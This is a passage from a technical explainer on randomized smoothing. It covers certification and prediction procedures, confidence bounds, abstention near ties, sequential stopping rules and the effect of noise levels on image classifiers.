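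Avoiding this loss takes little extra computation. Raising n0 from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of noisy runs by less than 1% and nearly eliminates wrong choices at p_A = 0.55. The single-sample version at level α/2 also avoids the problem because it uses all 100,000 votes to choose the class. Its threshold is about 50,520 votes instead of 50,490.

### Half of all votes, or more than the runner-up

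With two classes and n = 100, CERTIFY needs 66 votes for its candidate and PREDICT needs 67 for its winner. CERTIFY needs slightly fewer because it chooses its candidate from a separate selection sample, which lets it use a one-sided test. Including that sample, CERTIFY uses 200 noisy runs, compared with 100 for PREDICT.

With more than two classes, the comparison changes because CERTIFY measures the candidate's votes against half of all votes, while PREDICT measures the winner's votes against the runner-up's. PREDICT accepts the vote of 31 to 9 out of 100 from the previous section, but CERTIFY would still require 66 votes for the candidate.

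More votes do not close this gap. Suppose the top class has probability 0.45 and five other classes have 0.11 each. PREDICT almost always returns the top class from 1,000 votes. CERTIFY would need 50,490 of 100,000 votes for that class, which gets 45,000 on average, so it almost surely abstains. Yet the formula with both probabilities shows that g's answer is stable within a radius of R = 0.55σ, or about 0.28 at σ = 0.5.

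The ½ rule does little harm if one runner-up takes nearly all the remaining probability, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical. In that case, the top class has more than half the probability whenever it has a clear lead. The rule becomes harmful when the votes are spread over several classes.

### Bounding the runner-up separately

The alternative is to compute a lower bound L on the candidate's probability and an upper bound U on the probability of every rival. The radius is then

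R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(U)),

and the procedure abstains if L ≤ U. The ½ rule is the special case U = 1 − L. A smaller U permits answers with L below ½, but it takes up part of the error level.

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) needed such bounds in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, for classifiers that return the k most likely classes. They certify the distance within which a given class stays in that set. A class drops out only if it falls behind k others, so it can be certified with far less than half the votes. Suppose a class has probability 0.40, its closest rival has 0.35, and no other class has more than 0.05. The class is guaranteed to stay in first place only within 0.07σ, but in the top two within 0.70σ.

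Jia and colleagues compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for each of the c classes at level α/c. By the Bonferroni correction, the bounds all hold with probability at least 1 − α. They rejected two standard methods for simultaneous intervals. One requires an expected count of at least five for every class, a condition that many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't meet. The other's confidence level is only approximately 1 − α.

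On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, they certified 46.6% of images at radius 0.5 for a single answer, 57.8% for sets of three and 62.8% for sets of five. The higher figures for sets come mainly from the easier task. Cohen and colleagues had certified 46% for a single answer with the same kind of model and the ½ rule, so the separate bounds made little difference in that case.

For ImageNet, α/c is one in a million. The correction reduces the certified radius most when there are few votes or when p_A is close to 1. If all 10,000 votes go to one class, the certified radius is 3.20σ under the ½ rule and 2.99σ with the bounds at α/c.

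### Grouping the unlikely classes

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the correction by treating unlikely classes as a group. Their class partitioning method uses the selection votes to form the groups:

1. Put the leading class and the class in second place in separate buckets, and all other classes in a joint bucket.
2. While the joint bucket has more votes than second place, move its largest class into a bucket of its own.
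3. Draw n fresh votes. Compute a lower bound for the leading class and an upper bound for every other bucket, each at level α/c*, where c* is the number of buckets.
4. Use the largest of the upper bounds as U.

The method is valid because a group is at least as likely as any of its members, so an upper bound on the group's probability is also an upper bound on each member's. Step 2 keeps the joint bucket from becoming so large that it determines U.

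Suppose the 100 selection votes split into 45, 20, 10 and 8 for the four leading classes, with 17 scattered over the rest. The joint bucket starts with 35 votes, more than the 20 for second place. Giving the class with 10 votes its own bucket leaves 25 in the joint bucket, and doing the same for the class with 8 leaves 17. This is below 20, so the method stops with five buckets, and each bound gets an error level of 0.0002 instead of 0.000001.

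Delattre and colleagues tested the partitioning method on 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 estimation votes per image. It typically used three to five buckets. Bounds at α/c certified more images than the ½ rule when heavy noise spread the votes over many classes, and fewer when the votes were concentrated. The partitioning method came close to the better of the two in both cases and did best of the three in between. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet, which has more classes to group. The researchers present these results as curves and do not quantify the improvement.

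They also argue that earlier work, including Voráček's, is wrong to use only two bounds at α/2 each, one for the leading class and one for the runner-up. The objection applies if the same votes pick the leading class and bound its probability, as in the example with ten equal classes. But if separate votes pick the candidate, two bounds at α/2 are enough for any number of classes.

Let b be the most likely rival of the candidate. The identity of b is unknown, but it does not depend on the estimation votes, so an upper bound computed from b's own count would be too low with probability at most α/2. The procedure instead uses the highest rival count, which is at least as large as b's, so the resulting U is at least as large as b's own bound. Whenever b's own bound is high enough, U therefore covers b and every less likely rival. Choosing the rival after the vote is harmless here because it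 can only raise the upper bound. Choosing the candidate from the same votes could push its lower bound above its true probability, so the candidate needs a separate sample.

The table compares the rules for 10,000 estimation votes among 1,000 classes, assuming the counts match the selection votes above. The candidate gets 4,500 votes, the second-place class gets 2,000, the next two get 1,000 and 800, and the remaining 1,700 are scattered among the other classes.

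| Rule | Error level per bound | L | U | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ rule | 0.001 | 0.435 | 0.565 | abstains |
| Every class bounded | 0.000001 | 0.426 | 0.220 | 0.29σ |
| Five buckets | 0.0002 | 0.432 | 0.215 | 0.31σ |
| Candidate and highest rival | 0.0005 | 0.434 | 0.214 | 0.31σ |
| Exact probabilities | none | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.36σ |

Most of the benefit comes from dropping the ½ rule. The choice among the other three matters much less, and its effect shrinks further with more votes. At 100,000 votes in the same proportions, bounding every class gives 0.338σ, and the two bounds at α/2 give 0.344σ.

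The two-bound rule also gives nearly as large a radius where the ½ rule is strong. If L is valid, no other class can have probability above 1 − L, so the procedure can use the smaller of U and 1 − L without raising the total error probability above α. The radius shrinks only because L is computed at level α/2 instead of α. With 100,000 unanimous votes, it falls from 3.81σ to 3.79σ.

A rule with two bounds still abstains more often than PREDICT. For the vote of 31 to 9 out of 100, L is about 0.17 and U is about 0.22, so the procedure abstains because L is below U. Requiring that two intervals not overlap is stricter than testing directly whether one class is more likely than the other. PREDICT can use the direct test because it does not compute a radius and so does not need probability bounds.

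### When some noisy copies are thrown out

Some systems discard noisy copies on which the base model is unsure and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that such a filter can invalidate the usual certificate. If the filter keeps one copy in ten and a class gets 90% of the remaining votes, only 9% of all noisy copies were both kept and assigned to that class. The proof of the radius formula applies to the 9% but not to the 90%, because the share of copies that pass the filter changes as the input moves.

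In their simplest example, the input is a single number, −0.1, and the noise has σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy values below −1, which f assigns to one class, and values above 1, which f assigns to the other. The first class gets 57.6% of the kept votes, and putting the vote shares into the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the predicted class changes at 0, only 0.1 from the input.

Their algorithm keeps the filtered classifier and corrects the certificate. It selects a candidate on one sample and draws a fresh sample of N noisy copies, as CERTIFY does. It then counts rejected copies as a separate outcome and divides every count by N, not by the number kept. For the rivals it computes two upper bounds:

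- The direct bound is the largest of the Clopper–Pearson upper bounds for the individual rivals.
- The complement bound is 1 minus a lower bound on the combined probability of the candidate and rejection. It comes from earlier work by Sheikholeslami and colleagues.

The algorithm sets U to the smaller of the two rival bounds and abstains if L ≤ U. It assigns a third of the error level to the candidate's bound and a third to each rival bound, then splits the direct bound's third equally among the rivals.

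Khilji and colleagues tried this on a published image model whose filter keeps a noisy copy only if the model's confidence is above 0.9. They used σ = 0.25, 100 selection votes, 10,000 copies for estimation and a total error level of 0.001. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images without a certificate and the share certified correctly at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set with the same classes.

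| Method | Abstained, CIFAR-10 | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Certified, CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, direct bound only | 11.28% | 31.37% | 17.07% |
| Filter, complement bound only | 11.32% | 32.21% | 17.57% |
| Filter, both bounds | 11.25% | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| No filter | 8.78% | 39.17% | 23.95% |

The combined algorithm abstained slightly less often than the complement bound alone, but it certified slightly fewer images at radius 0.5. The loss from splitting the error level three ways roughly offset the gain from the additional bound. Part of that loss is avoidable. By the argument about the highest rival count, the direct bound does not need to divide its share of the error level by the number of rivals, since the algorithm uses only the largest of the rivals' bounds.

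The filter did more harm than any choice of bound. Using vote shares among the kept copies would have given 60.07% on CIFAR-10, but the certificate behind that figure is invalid. In a test of 128 CIFAR-10.1 images, the researchers found 12 for which the filtered classifier's answer changed within the supposedly certified radius. They also compared nine confidence thresholds, including zero, and certified accuracy was highest without a filter.

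## What the guarantee says when two classes are nearly tied

Proposition 1 limits the probability that PREDICT returns a wrong class, counting runs in which it abstains. It doesn't limit the probability that an answer is wrong once PREDICT has returned one. Both probabilities are tiny if one class has a clear lead, but if two classes are nearly tied, the second can approach one half even though the first stays below α.

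### Errors among all runs and errors among answers

The proposition counts every run, including the runs that end in abstention. To get the error rate among answers, we divide by the probability that PREDICT answers at all:

P(wrong, given an answer) = P(wrong class returned) / P(answer).

The left side is a conditional probability, and the numerator is a marginal probability of at most α, so the conditional error is at most α / P(answer). If PREDICT answers in 90% of runs at α = 0.001, at most 0.11% of its answers are wrong. If it answers in only 0.1% of runs, the bound is 100%, so all of its answers could be wrong.

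Hung and Fithian's theorem, on which PREDICT relies, bounds the chance of an answer given that a wrong class has won the vote, but not the chance that a wrong class has won given that there is an answer.

Sood describes an extreme version of this problem in scientific publishing. If journals print only results with p-values of at most α, every printed result whose null hypothesis is true is a false finding, even though the researchers ran each test correctly. PREDICT applies the same filter by showing users a class only when its p-value is at most α.

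### A vote of 51% to 49%

Suppose f returns only two classes, with p_A = 0.51 and p_B = 0.49, and PREDICT draws 100 votes at α = 0.001. The winner needs 67 votes. The top class gets that many with probability 0.00087 and the runner-up with probability 0.00021. PREDICT therefore abstains in about 99.9% of runs and returns the wrong class in about 0.02%, well within α. But the error rate among its rare answers is

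0.00021 / (0.00087 + 0.00021) ≈ 0.19.

Excluding abstentions, about 19% of the answers are wrong. The theorem still holds because wrong answers are rare across all runs, including those that end in abstention. The runner-up wins about 38% of the 100-sample votes, and only about 0.06% of those wins pass the test.

The table gives the same quantities for other pairs of probabilities, again with 100 votes and α = 0.001.

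| p_A | p_B | Runs with an answer | Runs with a wrong answer | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0.50 | just below 0.50 | 0.087% | 0.044% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.11% | 0.021% | 19% |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.18% | 0.0097% | 5.4% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.98% | 0.0008% | 0.08% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 9.1% | 0.000004% | 0.00005% |

The conditional error falls below α only when p_A is close to 0.55. At that point PREDICT still abstains in 99% of runs.

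A short formula explains the last column. Take any sequence of votes in which the runner-up leads by d votes, and swap the two classes. In the new sequence the top class leads by d, and the new sequence is (p_A/p_B)^d times as likely as the old one. With two classes, therefore,

P(wrong, given a lead of d) = 1 / (1 + (p_A/p_B)^d).

The smallest lead that passes is 67 − 33 = 34. For probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the formula gives a 20% chance that an answer with that lead is wrong, and slightly less for larger leads. For 0.60 and 0.40, the chance is about one in a million. As the two probabilities become equal, their ratio approaches 1, and so does any power of it. The share of wrong answers therefore approaches one half, however large a lead the test requires. A smaller α makes answers near a tie rarer but does not change this limit.

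More votes help for any fixed gap, because the expected lead grows in proportion to n while the required lead grows only with its square root. When the two classes have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, about 1% of the returned answers are wrong with 1,000 votes, and fewer than one in a million with 10,000. Closer ties still produce frequent errors. At 0.501 and 0.499, 19% of the returned answers are wrong even with 10,000 votes.

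The error rate among answers thus depends on p_A and p_B, which nobody knows exactly. Calculating it would require an assumption about how often inputs are this close to a tie, whereas the marginal guarantee holds without one.

At an exact tie, Sood would count either answer as an error, so the error probability jumps to 0.087%, twice its value when the classes are almost tied. The same jump occurs in comparisons of two Gaussian measurements.

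### What the vote counts add

A user who sees the vote counts as well as the class can often tell when an answer came from a near-tie. In the 51% to 49% example, more than half of the answers have exactly the minimum of 67 votes. An input with p_A = 0.9 gets about 90 votes and almost never as few as 67.

Hung and Fithian show that when the test passes, the lower end of the ordinary two-sided confidence interval comparing the top two classes is a valid lower bound on the winner's lead over every rival. In their Iowa poll, Trump had at least 7.5% more support than Cruz, at 95% confidence. When the bound is applied to PREDICT at α = 0.001, a vote of 90 to 10 implies that the winner is at least three times as likely as the runner-up. For a vote of 67 to 33, the lower bound on the winner's lead is less than 1%.

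The guarantee for this bound also covers all runs, so the bound can be wrong more often than α among the runs that produce an answer. But a large bound is very unlikely to come from a near-tie. If the two class probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the chance that either class gets 90 or more votes is far below one in a billion.

### One query, many queries and repeated queries

For a single query, α is the risk that a user accepts by calling PREDICT. If PREDICT returns an answer, the probability that this answer is wrong may be much lower or much higher than α.

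If PREDICT is called once on each of many inputs, the expected number of wrong answers is at most α times the number of inputs. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 inputs, that is at most 10. If PREDICT answers 9,000 of them, 10 errors would be about 0.11% of the answers. Near-ties add few errors because they rarely produce an answer. A thousand inputs with class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would yield about one answer in total.

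The chance that at least one answer is wrong can still be large. If each call errs with probability 0.001, a thousand calls have a 63% chance of producing at least one error. A user who needs every answer to be right must use a smaller α for each call.

The average over many inputs is also no longer a useful guide if someone singles out the near-ties. An attacker can create near-ties on purpose, as a later section explains, but a user who retries after each abstention singles them out by accident. For example, the user might keep calling PREDICT on the input with p_A = 0.51, with 100 fresh votes each time, until it returns a class, and accept that answer.

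| Calls allowed | Chance of an answer | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 13% |
| no limit | 100% | 19% |

Each call has its own error level of α = 0.001, so m calls have a total error probability of up to mα. By the fifth call, the chance of a wrong answer is slightly above α. In Voráček's words, after one inconclusive test "we have already spent our failure budget."

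Retrying also wastes most of the votes, because PREDICT discards the counts after each call. The user needs about 920 calls on average, or 92,000 votes. A single test planned in advance with that many votes would return the top class more than 99% of the time, with a negligible chance of error.

Keeping the old votes and testing the growing total at the same α also fails. When two classes are exactly tied, the lead fluctuates as votes are added, and if the user checks after every vote, it is certain to exceed 3.3 · √(n_A + n_B) eventually. The user would then get an answer despite the tie.

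A user who will make at most m calls can keep the overall error probability at or below α by running each call at level α/m. A user who does not want to fix m can run successive calls at decreasing levels that add up to α.

### How many votes separate two classes

The number of votes required follows from the lead D = n_A − n_B, where n_A and n_B are here the vote counts of the top class and the true runner-up. Each vote adds 1 to D with probability p_A, subtracts 1 with probability p_B, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After n votes, D has mean n(p_A − p_B) and, if p_A − p_B is small, a standard deviation close to √(n(p_A + p_B)).

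PREDICT returns the top class if D is at least about z_{α/2} standard deviations, where z_q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. For α = 0.001, z_{α/2} is 3.29. To pass with probability 1 − β, which statisticians call the power of the test, the mean of D must lie another z_β standard deviations above the threshold:

n(p_A − p_B) ≥ (z_{α/2} + z_β) √(n(p_A + p_B)).

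Solving for n gives

n ≈ (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (p_A + p_B) / (p_A − p_B)².

For 90% power, z_β is 1.28, and the squared sum is about 20.9.

| p_A | p_B | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 520 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 2,100 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 52,000 |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 5.2 million |
| 0.11 | 0.09 | 10,500 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of votes required. The last row has the same gap as 0.51 against 0.49 but needs only a fifth as many votes, because the two classes together receive a fifth of the total and their counts fluctuate less.

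Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph. At that speed, 52,000 votes would take more than a minute. A user does not know the gap before sampling and so cannot choose n to fit it. A fixed n is more than most inputs need but is still too small for some.

### A lower bound for every stopping rule

An obvious alternative is to keep drawing votes until the result is clear. Shah, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Mode Estimation with Oracle Queries*, proved a limit on how much this can save. They consider rules that may stop at any time but must then name a class, and that name the most likely class with probability at least 1 − α whatever the class probabilities are. Every such rule needs, on average, at least

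p_A / (p_A − p_B)² · ln(1 / (2.4α))

votes. For 0.51 against 0.49 at α = 0.001, this is about 7,700.

The proof compares the true probabilities with a nearby alternative in which the runner-up is barely ahead:

1. Under the true probabilities, the rule must name class A with probability at least 1 − α. Under the alternative, it may do so with probability at most α.
2. The votes must therefore carry enough information to tell the two cases apart. The measure of information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely an observation is under the first distribution than under the second. The two requirements in step 1 force a total of at least ln(1/(2.4α)), which is about 6.0 here.
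3. Each vote contributes the same amount on average, so the total is the expected number of votes times the divergence for one vote.
4. Moving both classes to just past the midpoint between p_A and p_B gives the alternative that is hardest to distinguish. Its divergence per vote is at most (p_A − p_B)² / p_A, which leads to the bound.

Step 4 loosens the bound by a factor of almost four in this example. The exact divergence is close to (p_A − p_B)² / (2(p_A + p_B)), or 0.0002 per vote, which makes the bound about 30,000 votes. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2022) use this sharper form in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*.

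PREDICT with 100 votes does not contradict the bound, because PREDICT can abstain. The same proof also covers procedures that can abstain. Suppose a procedure's probability of returning a wrong class never exceeds 0.001, and it returns the top class in 90% of runs when the two class probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. Step 2 then gives a minimum of about 29,000 votes on average, so allowing abstention in a tenth of runs lowers the bound only slightly. PREDICT requires 52,000 votes, less than twice this minimum, so no better test could resolve near-ties with only a few votes.

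### Sampling in stages

Stopping early saves much more on inputs with a clear lead. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early-stopping scheme for certification at a radius r chosen in advance. Certifying r requires p_A to be above the threshold Φ(r/σ), which is one half when r = 0, as in CERTIFY. For a positive r, the hard inputs are those with p_A close to the threshold, even if the runner-up is far behind.

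The scheme first tries to certify the radius with a small sample. If that fails, it moves to larger samples in turn, and it abstains if the largest also fails. In Voráček's account, the four sample sizes are 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. Each stage computes its lower bound at level α/4 to keep the total error probability at α. Horváth and colleagues report that the scheme uses up to 55 times fewer samples than a fixed sample size does.

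The smaller error level slightly reduces the radius that the scheme can certify. If all of the first 100 votes agree, the largest certifiable radius is 1.41σ, compared with 1.50σ for a single test at level α. The large jumps between stages can be a bigger drawback. An input that just fails at 100 votes is not tested again until 1,000, even if 150 would have been enough.

### Confidence sequences

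A confidence interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. Voráček replaces it with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every vote. With probability at least 1 − α, every one of these intervals contains the true p_A. A user can therefore check the interval after each vote and stop once it lies entirely above the threshold (the radius is certified) or entirely below it (the radius is not certified).

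Voráček builds these sequences in two ways. The simpler one computes a new Clopper–Pearson interval each time the number of votes doubles and keeps the old one in between. The interval after 2ᵏ votes uses the error level α/(k(k + 1)). These levels add up to α:

α/(1·2) + α/(2·3) + α/(3·4) + … = α.

At 131,072 votes, k is 17 and the level is α/306. This small level widens the interval only modestly, because the width depends on the error level only through the square root of its logarithm. In the experiments, Voráček recomputed the interval each time the sample grew by 10%, using a similar series of levels.

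The other construction is a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p_A had the value p. If p is the true value, no strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The procedure rules out p once the wealth reaches 1/α. The interval consists of all values not yet ruled out, and the same betting strategy works for every value.

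A gambler who bets at even odds on a coin with a 51% chance of heads does best by staking 2% of their current wealth on heads each time. With 51 heads in 100 flips, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.02⁵¹ · 0.98⁴⁹, or about 1.02. (Voráček gives 1.04, having treated a 2% loss as division by 1.02.) At this rate, it takes about 34,500 flips to multiply the wealth by 1,000 and reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair at α = 0.001. This gambler knows the bias, but in practice the strategy has to estimate it from earlier votes, which requires more votes.

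Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise at σ = 1. The table gives the average number of votes each method needed to decide whether a radius could be certified.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Confidence sequence, growing samples | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Confidence sequence, betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

At r = 0.5, betting needed about a quarter as many votes as the staged scheme. How much betting saves depends on the network. When Voráček retrained the network and repeated the experiment, the staged scheme averaged 4,150 votes at r = 0.5 and betting averaged 2,206, just over half as many.

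These averages are far below the usual 100,000 votes because p_A is well away from the threshold for most images. A few thousand votes may still not be enough to decide between two nearly tied classes.

### Comparing the leading classes after every vote

Jain and colleagues apply the same idea to the question that PREDICT asks, namely which class is most likely. Their rule, PPR-1v1, looks only at the two leading classes. PPR stands for prior-posterior ratio, a kind of confidence sequence that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas introduced in 2020, and 1v1 for one-versus-one. After each vote, with m = n_A + n_B, the rule computes

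(m + 1) · P(X = n_A), where X ~ Binomial(m, ½).

The procedure stops and returns the winner when the reciprocal of a gambler's wealth in a game against a fair coin is at most α/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of error no matter when the procedure stops.

The division by K − 1 comes from a union bound over the K − 1 wrong classes. A wrong class can be returned only if it beats the top class in their pairwise test, and each of these tests gets an equal share of the error level.

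With two classes and α = 0.001, PPR-1v1 stops at 100 votes if the split is at least 71 to 29. PREDICT requires 67 to 33, so being able to check after every vote raises PPR-1v1's threshold by four votes at this point. With 1,000 classes, PPR-1v1 requires 78 to 22, while PREDICT still requires 67 to 33.

One could avoid the factor K − 1 by running PREDICT on a growing set of votes, at sizes fixed in advance, with error levels that add up to α. The Hung–Fithian theorem accounts for the number of classes in each run, so the union bound has to cover only the repeated runs.

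A near-tie can greatly increase the number of votes needed. In experiments by Jain and colleagues with an error level of 0.01, PPR-1v1 stopped after 218 votes on average when the class probabilities were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but needed 33,660 when they were 0.35, 0.33, 0.12, 0.1 and 0.1. On the second distribution, a version that waits until the leading class's confidence interval lies above all others took 38,001 votes, and the algorithm of Shah and colleagues, which also compares intervals, took about 155,000.

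The sharper lower bound for that distribution is about 12,700 votes, and PPR-1v1 used two to three times as many. Jain and colleagues proved that this ratio approaches 1 as the error level goes to zero, but at 0.01 it is still well above 1.

A rule can stop sooner if its user assumes that near-ties do not occur. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows this when the user supplies a minimum gap. Jain and colleagues tested it on a simulated network of 1,600 computers, some of which returned false results. They assumed that at most 10% of the computers were dishonest and set the error limit at 0.005. The test needed fewer queries than PPR-1v1, but when the dishonest share exceeded 10%, its error rate rose above the limit, while that of PPR-1v1 stayed within it.

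### At an exact tie

No rule can both guarantee its answers and always stop with one. Suppose that a rule for two classes errs with probability at most α whenever one class is ahead, and consider an exact tie. For any fixed number of votes, the chance that the rule has stopped and named class A is almost the same at the tie as when class B is slightly ahead. Naming A is an error when B is ahead, so that chance is at most α. The same holds for naming B. At the tie, the rule therefore stops with an answer in at most 2α of runs, and in the rest it abstains or continues forever.

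Shah and colleagues' definition formally includes ties and accepts either tied class as correct. No rule can satisfy the definition at a tie, because the rule would have to stop with probability at least 1 − α. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that one class is strictly ahead, as do Jain and colleagues.

| Procedure | Use of the error level | At an exact tie |
|---|---|---|
| PREDICT | α for one test | abstains after n votes |
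| Four stages | α/4 for each stage | abstains after 120,000 votes |
| Confidence sequence | α over all sample sizes | runs on |
| PPR-1v1 | α/(K − 1) for each rival, over all sample sizes | runs on |

Each entry in the last column describes what happens with probability at least 1 − α. For the two certification methods in the middle rows, a tie means p_A equals the threshold for the chosen radius.

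Jain and colleagues mention that a rule can stop at ties if it accepts any class whose probability is within a tolerance ε of the highest. That may be enough for a poll, but the returned class could then differ from g(x), and the certified radius applies only to g(x).

The other way is to set a maximum number of votes and abstain on reaching it. The error guarantee still holds, because an abstention never counts as a wrong answer. Inputs with a clear lead still finish early. With two classes, α = 0.001 and p_A = 0.9, PPR-1v1 typically stops after 20 to 25 votes. But the maximum determines which near-ties remain unresolved. With 100,000 votes, even a single test at the full level α has 90% power only if the gap is at least 1.4 percentage points, or about 50.7% to 49.3%. A sequential rule needs a somewhat larger gap, because its earlier tests use up part of α.

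## How often smoothed classifiers abstain, and the effect of heavy noise

How often PREDICT abstains depends on how many real inputs are close to a tie. Cohen and colleagues measured the abstention rate on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. PREDICT abstained on 12% of the test images when it used 100 votes per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

| Votes | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
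|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

One sentence in the paper's appendix gives an abstention rate of 4% for 10,000 votes. The table and the main text both give 1%, and the shares in the last row add up to 100% only with that figure, so the sentence probably repeats the value for 1,000 votes.

Raising the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 increased the time per image from 0.15 to 15 seconds. PREDICT then answered on another 11% of the images, getting 4% right and 7% wrong. g misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT had abstained. Cohen and colleagues concluded that using only 100 votes reduces accuracy only slightly in practice.

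### Abstentions that more votes can remove

The abstention rate in the table falls by a factor of three or four each time the number of votes grows tenfold, because the lead PREDICT requires shrinks as a share of the votes. If two classes share all n votes, PREDICT at α = 0.001 needs a lead of about 3.3 · √n votes, which is 33 percentage points for 100 votes, 10 for 1,000 and 3.3 for 10,000. It abstains on most inputs whose true gap is smaller than this. If gaps of every size up to 33 points are about equally common, the abstention rate should fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, with each tenfold increase. The measured rates roughly fit this, with between 0.3% and 0.4% of the images in each percentage point of gap.

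The staged sampling scheme of Horváth and colleagues shows a similar pattern for certification. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, they tried to certify a radius of 0.25, which requires p_A to be above 0.84. The scheme stops early if a sample either certifies the radius or shows that certification is very unlikely. The share of inputs still undecided was 24.6% after the stage with 100 votes, 8.6% after the stage with 1,000, and 3.0% after the stage with 10,000.

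With enough votes, PREDICT will return a class for any input unless its top two classes are exactly tied, but more estimation votes cannot stop CERTIFY from abstaining when no class has a probability above ½ or when it has chosen the wrong candidate class.

Increasing the number of votes beyond the usual 100,000 prevents few further abstentions. Horváth and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 votes and again with a million. It returned the correct class on 65.8% of the images both times.

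### How noise spreads the votes

The simplest case is a two-class linear classifier, where an input at distance D from the boundary has p_A = Φ(D/σ). More noise therefore brings p_A closer to one half without changing the answer of g. With D = 0.25, p_A is 0.84 at σ = 0.25, 0.69 at σ = 0.5 and 0.60 at σ = 1. With 100 votes, PREDICT almost never abstains at σ = 0.25, but it abstains in 28% of runs at σ = 0.5 and 91% at σ = 1. To answer in 90% of runs, it needs about 40 votes at σ = 0.25, 140 at σ = 0.5 and 530 at σ = 1. Once σ is well above D, doubling σ quadruples the number of votes required.

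With more than two classes, noise can also push p_A below one half while the top class keeps a clear lead. PREDICT and CERTIFY then behave differently. The table shows a hypothetical input at increasing noise levels. "Votes for PREDICT" is the number of votes PREDICT needs to return an answer in about 90% of runs at α = 0.001.

| p_A | p_B | Votes for PREDICT | CERTIFY with 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
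| 0.85 | 0.05 | fewer than 30 | returns the class |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 90 | returns the class |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 180 | abstains |
| 0.22 | 0.20 | 22,000 | abstains |

Heavy noise therefore affects certification earlier than prediction when the votes scatter over many classes.

Abstention does not always rise with noise. If the noise hides the input completely, the base classifier may return the same class for almost every noisy copy. Both procedures would then return that class with confidence, but the result would carry no information about the input.

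### Accuracy at higher noise levels

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate base classifier for each noise level and ran CERTIFY with 100,000 votes. The table shows the share of test images for which CERTIFY returned the correct class, regardless of the radius.

| σ | Correct, CIFAR-10 | Wrong or abstained, CIFAR-10 | Correct, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 17% | not reported |
| 0.25 | 77% | 23% | 67% |
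| 0.50 | 66% | 34% | 57% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 53% | 44% |

On CIFAR-10, the share of inputs without a correct answer rose from 17% to 53%, but these figures do not separate errors from abstentions. The increase could come from inputs on which g confidently returns the wrong class, inputs whose top class has less than half the votes, or both.

A later experiment gives a lower bound on how often CERTIFY abstains. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, ran both procedures with 100,000 votes on 500 ImageNet images, using the network that Cohen and colleagues had trained at σ = 0.25. PREDICT was correct on 68.8% of the images and CERTIFY on 66.8%. With so many votes, CERTIFY almost always returns g(x) or abstains, so the 2-point difference means it abstained on about ten images that g classifies correctly. For a network trained differently at σ = 0.5, the figures were 57.2%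 and 55.4%, a difference of nine images.

These counts leave out the images that g gets wrong. In the PREDICT experiment, most abstentions were on such images, so CERTIFY's total abstention rate was probably well above 2%. For comparison, in the filtering experiments of Khilji and colleagues, the unfiltered CIFAR-10 classifier abstained on 8.78% of images at σ = 0.25.

The effect of a given σ also depends on image size. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, because the four noise values partly cancel. Cohen and colleagues use this to build a large-image classifier that shrinks the image and then applies a small-image classifier. At σ = 0.5, it outputs each class with exactly the same probability as the small-image classifier does at σ = 0.25. Its smoothed version therefore abstains equally often but certifies twice the radius. This may be why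 accuracy fell by 23 points on ImageNet but 30 on CIFAR-10 when σ rose from 0.25 to 1.

### Noise on features the attacker cannot change

The largest measured differences in abstention come from network security. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, studied language models that read a text description of a network connection and classify it as normal or as a type of attack. An attacker can directly set some features of a connection, such as packet sizes and the destination port, but not others, such as the number of bytes the remote server sends back. Li compared adding noise to every feature with adding it only to the features an attacker controls.

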